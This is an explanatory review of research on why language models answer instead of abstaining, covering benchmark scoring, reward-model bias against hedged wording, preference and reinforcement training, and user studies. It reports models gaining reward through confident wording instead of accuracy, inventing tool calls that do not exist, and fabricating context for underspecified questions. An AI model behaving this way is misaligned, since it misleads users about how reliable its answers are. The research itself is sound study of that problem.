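In an earlier experiment, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never gain anything. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When offered the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently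 do the arithmetic, but mostly failed to use it while they were also answering a question.

Splitting the task into three calls helped. The model answered the question in the first, estimated its confidence in that answer in the second, and decided whether to submit it in the third. With a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer, the average GPQA score per question across six models was −3.66 when the prompt did not mention the penalty, −3.47 when it did, and −1.31 with separate calls. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also gained far more from separate calls than from being told the penalty. Even with separate calls, the six-model average was below 0, the score for refusing every question. Splitting the task also lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small, because the models still refused questions on which even a random guess would have raised the score on average.

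These are 2024 and early 2025 models, but newer ones have shown the same rigidity. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models' abstention rates and reported confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also tried warnings of penalties of up to 100 points, on 11 frontier models, and by Moon's account found only a partial response.

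Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, submitting an answer only when the model's stated confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer. Both scores remained negative because the stated confidence was too high.

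Moon's experiments, published in November 2026, show how easily researchers can mistake the effect of wording for a response to the stakes. The experiments used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more as t rises.

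Abstention was already above 90%, which left little room for it to rise, but it also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions in the same format. Moon also told the 12 versions how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46, but its abstention on real questions also barely changed with the threshold.

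*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the stated threshold did have a marked effect on abstention in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, as did the model's earlier confidence in its answer. The threshold alone predicted much of the variation in abstention, and adding confidence improved the prediction. But a model can respond to a threshold and still be far from following it. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

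Models can learn to respond more strongly to a stated confidence threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a different threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty. As the stated threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

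An earlier attempt with the same kind of reward failed, which He and colleagues attribute to how the training method rescales rewards. The method generates a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary within the group. If half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the rescaled values are −1 and +1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the rescaling removes most of the information about the threshold. He and colleagues dropped this step and limited how far large penalties could dominate training.

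### How a score can change a model

Models mostly don't work out the best strategy from the scoring rule, so right-or-wrong scoring has to influence them through what developers do with the scores. If models did work it out, new instructions on a benchmark would be enough to stop them guessing.

A benchmark's scoring affects a model only if developers train on the benchmark or use it to choose which version to release. Developers may train on the benchmark's questions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a popular benchmark that is also used for reinforcement learning, during which the score directly changes the model's weights. A developer may instead use a benchmark only to compare finished versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but the version that guesses more is more likely to reach users.

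Ravikumar distinguishes between the training signal, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about the deployed product, where a wrong answer about medicine or law does harm. His proposals address the choice of which model to release. They affect training only when a benchmark is also used as training data, and he relies on training for honesty to address the deployed product.

The evidence that benchmark scores affect which models developers release is indirect. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI publishes similar figures. This shows that developers care about the scores, but not that any developer passed over a more cautious model because of them. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Ravikumar traces a particular release to a leaderboard. The SimpleQA comparison is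 even some evidence against an effect, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although its accuracy was two points below o4-mini's.

The announcement says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do set the wrong incentives. The weaker claim, about incentives, is well supported because under right-or-wrong scoring, a developer who trains a model to abstain gets no credit for the errors the model avoids and loses the points it would have earned from lucky guesses. It is unknown how often this has changed a developer's decision.

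### Changing the scoreboards

Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score correct, wrong and abstained responses separately and publish abstention rates. A model that is right on 85% of the questions it attempts correctly answers about 81% of all questions if it skips 5% of them, but only 51% if it skips 40%. Ravikumar also proposes ranking models by their average points at each of a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the ranking that matches how serious an error is for them.

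The third change is to report results separately for different kinds of question, including some that the model cannot answer with what the task provides, such as the current time in a particular town when it has no clock or search tool. The fourth is to publish calibration measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability of being correct and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is hard to compare between models that answer different shares of the questions, because a model that answers only when it is confident will tend to look better.

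Scoring depends on accurate answer keys. Ravikumar cites a review that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A model that rightly abstains on a flawed question scores lower than one that gives the key's wrong answer. Ravikumar also wants abstention rates broken down by language and population group. A model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the knowledge deserves credit, but an overall average would hide how little it helps Swahili speakers.

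A benchmark has to tell models how to abstain, and in Moon's experiments the wording of that instruction affected how often models abstained far more than the threshold did. Ravikumar foresees part of this problem, noting that companies can retrain their own models to use a required abstention format, while testers usually run open models with a fixed prompt. He suggests that the benchmark supply the prompt. That would make the comparison fairer, but the ranking could still depend on which prompt the designers chose.

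### Objections to the reform

Any threshold can be criticised as arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the question, the application and the user. But they argue that stating the threshold makes grading objective even if the number is picked at random, because the model knows the rule and the same behaviour is best at every threshold. This would answer the criticism if models followed stated thresholds, but they mostly don't. Until they do, the chosen threshold still determines which model ranks first, as the SimpleQA figures show, so Ravikumar's use of a range of thresholds is the better solution.

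Negative marking is also an old idea. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use it or have used it, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Wu and colleagues had already put explicit penalties into prompts. Kalai's group adds the demand that the main benchmarks adopt the practice. They argue that a few specialist tests have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing, and they quote the statement in Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". That record supports their diagnosis, but it also suggests that leaderboards may be slow to change.

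The more serious objection is that developers can train models to be honest whatever the leaderboards reward. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have measurably improved abstention this way, without any change to the benchmarks. He conjectures that such training works when a model has low confidence in a doubtful answer, but fails when the model is confident and wrong. He thinks that fixing these confident errors requires scoring reform, but that scoring reform alone would not be enough.

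It is unclear why a leaderboard would succeed there. A model that is confidently wrong will answer whatever the penalty. Losing points might lead its developers to improve its calibration, but they could do that without a leaderboard. A stronger argument for reform than necessity is that a developer who trains for honesty may currently have to accept a lower published score.

Ravikumar says he would treat scoring reform as a complement to honesty training, and no longer as a prerequisite, if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a calibrated abstention benchmark, with results broken down by questions that the task makes unanswerable. He admits that this test is a proxy, because it uses questions that nobody could answer with the tools provided, while his conjecture is about a particular model's overconfidence on questions it can't answer.

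## How people's preference for confident answers enters training

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers cannot score every response as they would on a benchmark. In preference training, they rely on people's choices between responses instead. If those people mark a response down for admitting doubt, training can unintentionally teach the model to leave the doubt out.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

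Developers call the model that predicts raters' choices a reward model. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that gives a response y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y), instead of producing probabilities for the next token. The Bradley-Terry formula, which *RewardUQ* (2026) uses to describe preference data, turns the scores of two responses, y and y′, into the probability that a rater prefers y:

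P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing a response. If raters like correct answers and also dislike hedged ones, both preferences affect the same score.

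Developers then train the language model to raise this score, often with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO.

Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an extra 0.3 for sounding sure. Under the formula, raters would pick the surer of two otherwise equal responses 57% of the time, which is only a slight bias. Now compare a version of the model that expresses its doubts and is right 70% of the time with one that always sounds sure and is right 65% of the time. Their average rewards are

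- with doubts: 0.70 × 2 = 1.40
- always sure: 0.65 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.60

The less accurate version wins because the bonus is worth as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy. In practice, a model may be able to get the bonus without losing any accuracy. Changing the wording is much easier than learning more facts.

Training can also greatly amplify a slight bias toward confident wording. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model and instead treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to a response, and β controls how far training can move the model. If β is 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.3 for confident wording multiplies the odds of that wording by e³, or about 20. If training fitted the reward exactly, a model that began by using confident wording half the time would end up using it about 95% of the time.

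The same bonus can make guessing score higher than abstaining. When the model has a 30% chance of being right, a confident-sounding guess averages 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 points. "I don't know" scores higher only if raters value it enough that the reward model gives it more than 0.9.

### Evidence of a bias against doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners, so they were penalising expressed doubt rather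 than rewarding bold claims.

These differences are small and may not be due to wording alone. When the same researchers had nine models answer exam questions, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of strengthened ones. Raters may therefore have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse.

The reward model penalized hedging much more than the raters in the datasets did. For questions about national capitals, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time. However, the test scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer after them, so it may exaggerate the penalty for complete responses.

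To hold response quality fixed, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to the same existing responses. Reward models consistently scored a response higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, even when the original dataset had marked that response as the worse of a pair.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou's group had used. They compared the scores for "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy at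 picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining the reward models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain wording, and subtracted it. Afterwards, the models tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging had not been making the models more accurate.

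All of this evidence concerns hedges and confidence scores. A rater who dislikes "I'm not sure, but I think it's Tuesday" might dislike "I don't know" even more, since it offers no answer, but these experiments did not test that.

### Whether the bias makes models commit too often

Comparisons of models before and after preference training suggest that it affects their confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite. A GPT-3 model that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences still used more weakeners. The best-known case is GPT-4, whose later training weakened the base model's calibration.

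These models are old, and the comparisons can also be explained without bias among raters. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely to be right. Next-word training has the lowest loss when the model gives that answer a probability of 60%, but a reward for the better response is highest when the model gives that answer every time. Confidence measured from the model's probabilities will then be close to 100%, even if the raters did not care how sure the model sounded.

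*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of a model from the Mistral 7B family. The base model and the fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version trained with direct preference optimization. The paper attributes the difference to the training loss, because only the first two versions were trained with losses that reward accurate probabilities. The training loss would explain GPT-4's change at least as well as rater bias does.

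To test whether a reward model's bias toward confident answers causes over-commitment, an experiment could train two copies of one model on the same prompts, using reward models that differ only in how they score expressed doubt. If the bias is a cause, the copy trained with the biased reward model should answer more of the questions that it has too little evidence to settle.

Leng and colleagues came close to this by further training a reward model to give good responses higher scores when they stated high confidence, and bad responses higher scores when they stated low confidence. They then ran PPO on the same prompts with the original reward model and with the corrected one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the correction cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) from 0.22 to 0.12, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. When the models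 answered without reasoning first, calibration error fell on all six test sets for both Llama and Mistral 7B.

This is good evidence that a reward model's treatment of confidence changes the language model's stated confidence, but weaker evidence that the language model learned to give lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose only from about 51% to 56%. Much of the improvement in calibration probably came from lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

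In the same results, ordinary preference training did not always damage calibration. Standard PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on four of the six test sets, compared with the fine-tuned model it started from. The prompts in that run did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to reward. When some of the prompts did ask for one, and the reward model was still uncorrected, the error was higher than the fine-tuned model's on five of the six. The bias seems to do most harm when training prompts ask for confidence scores.

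Nobody measured abstention in these runs, and the results don't show that the reward model's bias came from raters. To test whether it did, a developer could add pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge to the training data, mark each version as better equally often, and check whether the resulting reward model still penalised hedging. Rater bias cannot be the whole cause of over-commitment, since abstention in the Tülu 3 models had already dropped during fine-tuning, before preference training began.

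Preference training can also reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise and reject many of these, but they are much less likely to notice when a model gets someone's birthday wrong.

### What an available answer does to readers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people who get a wrong answer from a model still decide that the question is too uncertain to settle. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used questions about small visual details in films that online text rarely mentions, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these details wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline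 to answer.

In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In the fifth, its advice appeared automatically. Some groups in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives percentages of all questions, first without AI advice and then with it.

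| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36 → 6 | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44 → 3 | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 |
| 2 | yes | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 |
| 3 | no | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 |
| 3 | yes | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 |
| 4 (automatic advice) | no | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 |
| 4 (automatic advice) | yes | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 |

People with access to the advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence among unpaid participants also rose, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

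Constantin's news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) presents this rise in confidence alongside a drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%. The three results do not describe the same people, because the "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b and the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4.

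Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but not careful enough. They asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Among people with access to advice, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the share of "I don't know" responses never exceeded 8%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this.

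With these payments, answering is worthwhile only when a person is more than 50% sure. In experiment 2, paid participants with access to advice got 17% of questions right and 81% wrong, declined 2%, and lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question. Those without advice lost about 1.3 cents per question, and either group would have lost nothing by declining every question.

The experiments do not show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where it is often right. They also do not isolate the effect of confident wording. No group saw an AI that hedged or abstained, so any answer might have had a similar effect, however it was worded. Adding a group whose AI sometimes said "I don't know" would show whether a model's abstention makes its users more willing to abstain.

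Outside the laboratory, errors are less frequent but can still be hard to spot. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report on 22 of these questions, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the chatbots were reliable on many of them. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. When users don't say where they live, such questions are underspecified. An answer that is correct for England may mislead someone in Scotland, who gets no warning to check it if the chatbot omits a caveat.

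According to the second International AI Safety Report, people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*).

### When hedged wording helps

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test how readers respond to expressions of confidence and doubt. Participants saw the opening of an AI's answer to a question about an obscure capital city, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on answers that expressed confidence about 90% of the time and looked up hedged ones about 90% of the time. They also relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, which suggests that readers will treat an answer as certain even when the model doesn't say it is.

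Other groups played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When confident wording always came with right answers and hedged wording with wrong ones, one group made the correct choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and chose correctly only 86% of the time in the last 30, when the wording was accurate again. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead, and recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that false confidence does more lasting damage than unnecessary doubt.

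Hedges in that game matched the errors almost perfectly, unlike real hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It lowered their reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Poelitz and colleagues then varied how well the hedges matched the errors. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person who could not see the board told an AI which puzzle piece to place. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge on placements they knew were wrong. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and still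 accepted 74% of right ones.

A deployed model cannot reliably identify which of its placements are wrong. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, they could do more harm than good. Participants deferred to the expressed doubt without making better decisions.

Raters have good reason to mark down hedges that do not track a model's errors, because such hedges make answers longer and less useful. But a rater judges one pair of responses at a time, and whether hedges track errors only becomes clear over many responses. Even a rater who wants honest uncertainty may therefore be unable to tell a well-placed hedge from a reflexive one.

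Rewarding every hedge could teach a model to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages this by penalizing excess hedging. It allows more uncertain phrases in longer descriptions, and each one over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10%. Five extra hedges cut it by about 39% in total. The penalty is the same whether or not the doubt is justified.

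### Whether users would leave a model that declines

Developers may also fear that people will abandon a model that often says "I don't know" for a rival that always answers. The worry is plausible because users notice an abstention immediately, but notice a wrong answer only after checking it or acting on it.

People seem to trust chatbots less when they notice errors. In a British survey, YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinking*, 21% of those who often encountered hallucinations while gathering facts rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never encountered them. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust chatbots may check more answers and so find more errors. The one in nine in the title are daily users who say they have never encountered a hallucination. Some of them have probably just not noticed,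 so a model's wrong guesses would not reduce their trust in it.

How much people want an answer also depends on what they could lose if it is wrong. The participants who could lose money consulted the AI less often, even though nobody told them that its advice was bad. So the commercial case against abstention is probably weakest in fields such as medicine and law, where errors have serious consequences. It is strongest when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly, because its users then have a good reason to switch. Users have less reason to leave if the model helps them when it abstains, for example by giving a dog owner a dosing formula and asking for the dog's weight instead of saying only "I don't know".

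OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that at least one large developer did not expect frequent abstention on obscure facts to be commercially disastrous. But the release is weak evidence of how users reacted, since few of them often ask about such facts. A better test would be to randomly assign users to versions of a model that decline to answer at different rates, and track how many keep using each version. The trial would need to last long enough for users to discover some of the wrong answers, because a short one would capture their annoyance at abstentions but miss much of the effect of errors.

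## How training on checkable reasoning problems weakens abstention

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training seems to make models less willing to abstain, even though no rater can mark a response down for sounding unsure. Nearly every training problem has an answer, so "I don't know" almost never earns a reward.

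### How the reward treats abstention

A common algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, state it as

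A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. It answers correctly twice, answers incorrectly four times, and says "I don't know" twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the mean reward μ is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

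| Response | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Training discourages an abstention as much as a wrong answer because both receive a reward of 0. The rewards are the same under PPO, which compares them with a learned estimate instead of a group average.

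If none of the eight attempts is right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the model. The same happens if the model abstains all eight times. So this reward discourages abstention only on problems the model sometimes solves. Abstention on unanswerable questions can weaken only if the effect spreads from answerable problems.

When training discourages "I don't know" on one problem, the effect probably spreads easily to others, because the response is the same for every problem. A wrong number is usually specific to one problem, so discouraging the answer 14 on one does little to discourage 52 on the next. Ravikumar similarly argues that training on mathematics teaches a model to always produce a number, and that the habit carries over to questions it should decline.

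### The evidence from AbstentionBench

The best-known evidence comes from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It also includes answerable questions to detect over-abstention, which was rare on most datasets. The researchers tested 20 models and used another, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response was an abstention. On a sample that people had also labelled, its judgments matched the human labels 88% of the time.

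The mathematics and science problems came from three established tests, with everything before the final question deleted. One problem was reduced to "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 referred to a nonexistent earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

The main comparison matches two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on an average of 66% of the questions where it should have, and its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, on 46%. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71%, and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43%. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions, by 3 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. The paper's headline figure, a 24% average drop in abstention, is the average of the two falls in percentage points. In relative terms, abstention fell by 30% for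 Llama and 39% for Qwen.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that a stronger model had written, rather than through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The results therefore show that a model can pick up the habit of answering from another model's examples, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. The set-up may also have exaggerated the difference, because the researchers ended s1.1's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:", which alone could have prompted a definite answer.

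Tülu 3 allows a more direct test because its developers released a version from each stage of training. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Stage | 8B accuracy (%) | 8B abstention (%) | 70B accuracy (%) | 70B abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| After preference training | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
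| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

The last stage of Tülu's training lowered abstention by only one or two points and hardly changed accuracy, so it may have been too light to show what heavier training does. The gains from the earlier stages are also hard to interpret, because the training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the relevant questions with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also abstained on 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B and far more than the two models trained by imitation. o1 has no non-reasoning version to compare it with, but its result shows that a reasoning model can abstain more often than s1.1.

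Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's question, telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in over-abstention. The researchers doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness, but the result shows that the models were already able to abstain on some of the questions they had answered without the prompt.

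### What happens when only the training changes

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured abstention in four small models before and after training them with reinforcement learning (PPO) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" in a set format if the model did not know the answer. Since all the problems had answers, that reply never earned a reward.

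Abstention fell in all four models after training. On human-written unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. None of the models had been good at abstaining before, and the training removed most of the ability they had. The measure counts only "I don't know" in the required format, so a model that explained in other words why a problem had no answer would have received no credit.

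The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems, for example by deleting a fact or making it vague, and rewarded only "I don't know" on the altered versions. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. The model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

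The next table compares the two kinds of training. Each cell gives the result with solvable problems only, then with 10% unanswerable ones.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable maths (%) | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, school maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
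| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training. When that share was 30%, its average abstention rate across the unanswerable test sets reached about 90%. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable mathematics fell from about 36% to 25%.

With this repair, the training set included some problems whose correct response was "I don't know". On solvable problems, that response still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the eight attempts in the earlier example had been at an unanswerable problem, the two abstentions would each have had an advantage of +1.73, and the six definite answers −0.58. Whether reinforcement learning damages abstention therefore depends on the training problems. A right-or-wrong reward can also teach a model to abstain if abstaining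 is the correct response to some of them.

Such a mixture also rewards abstaining on some hard problems that do have answers. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer earns the reward, and q the chance that the problem is unanswerable. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns q, so abstaining is better whenever q > p. For example, if the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and there is a 10% chance that the problem is unanswerable, the model should abstain. This incentive may explain some of the accuracy lost on a set of 40 competition problems, where three of the four models fell by 7 to 10 points. Faulty training data may also have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems.

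Shi and colleagues conclude from the results on factual questions that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The evidence for this is weak because none of the factual questions were answerable, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would also have scored 99%.

Two later studies of newer models support adding unanswerable problems to the training data. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. Even a reward based only on whether the final response was right improved abstention in all four, though it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that training on problems with missing premises did not harm performance on hard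 mathematics. The share of problems that a Qwen3 model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. Developers can also change the reward so that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer.

### Calling tools that do not exist

Many models can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, by writing a request that other software carries out. If someone asks a model with no clock for the current time in Park Forest Village, it should say that it can't find out. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. They counted how often the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

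Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it invented and misused tools more often in both versions of the test. This is the clearest evidence that the effect spreads beyond the training problems. The training also changed the model's internal activity much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, although they acknowledge that this does not explain why the model invents tools.

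Training the same model to use tools made it invent them much more often. Before training, it invented a tool in 34.8% of cases where it had none. This rose to 90.2% after training that required it to write out its reasoning before acting, but only to 41.4% after otherwise identical training without the reasoning. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than 3 points, so the increase was not part of a general decline.

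Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between 41.4% and 90.2% mainly to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also learned the task far better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached 0.28. It may have invented more tools because training changed it more. A fairer comparison would stop training both versions at the same reward and then count the invented tools.

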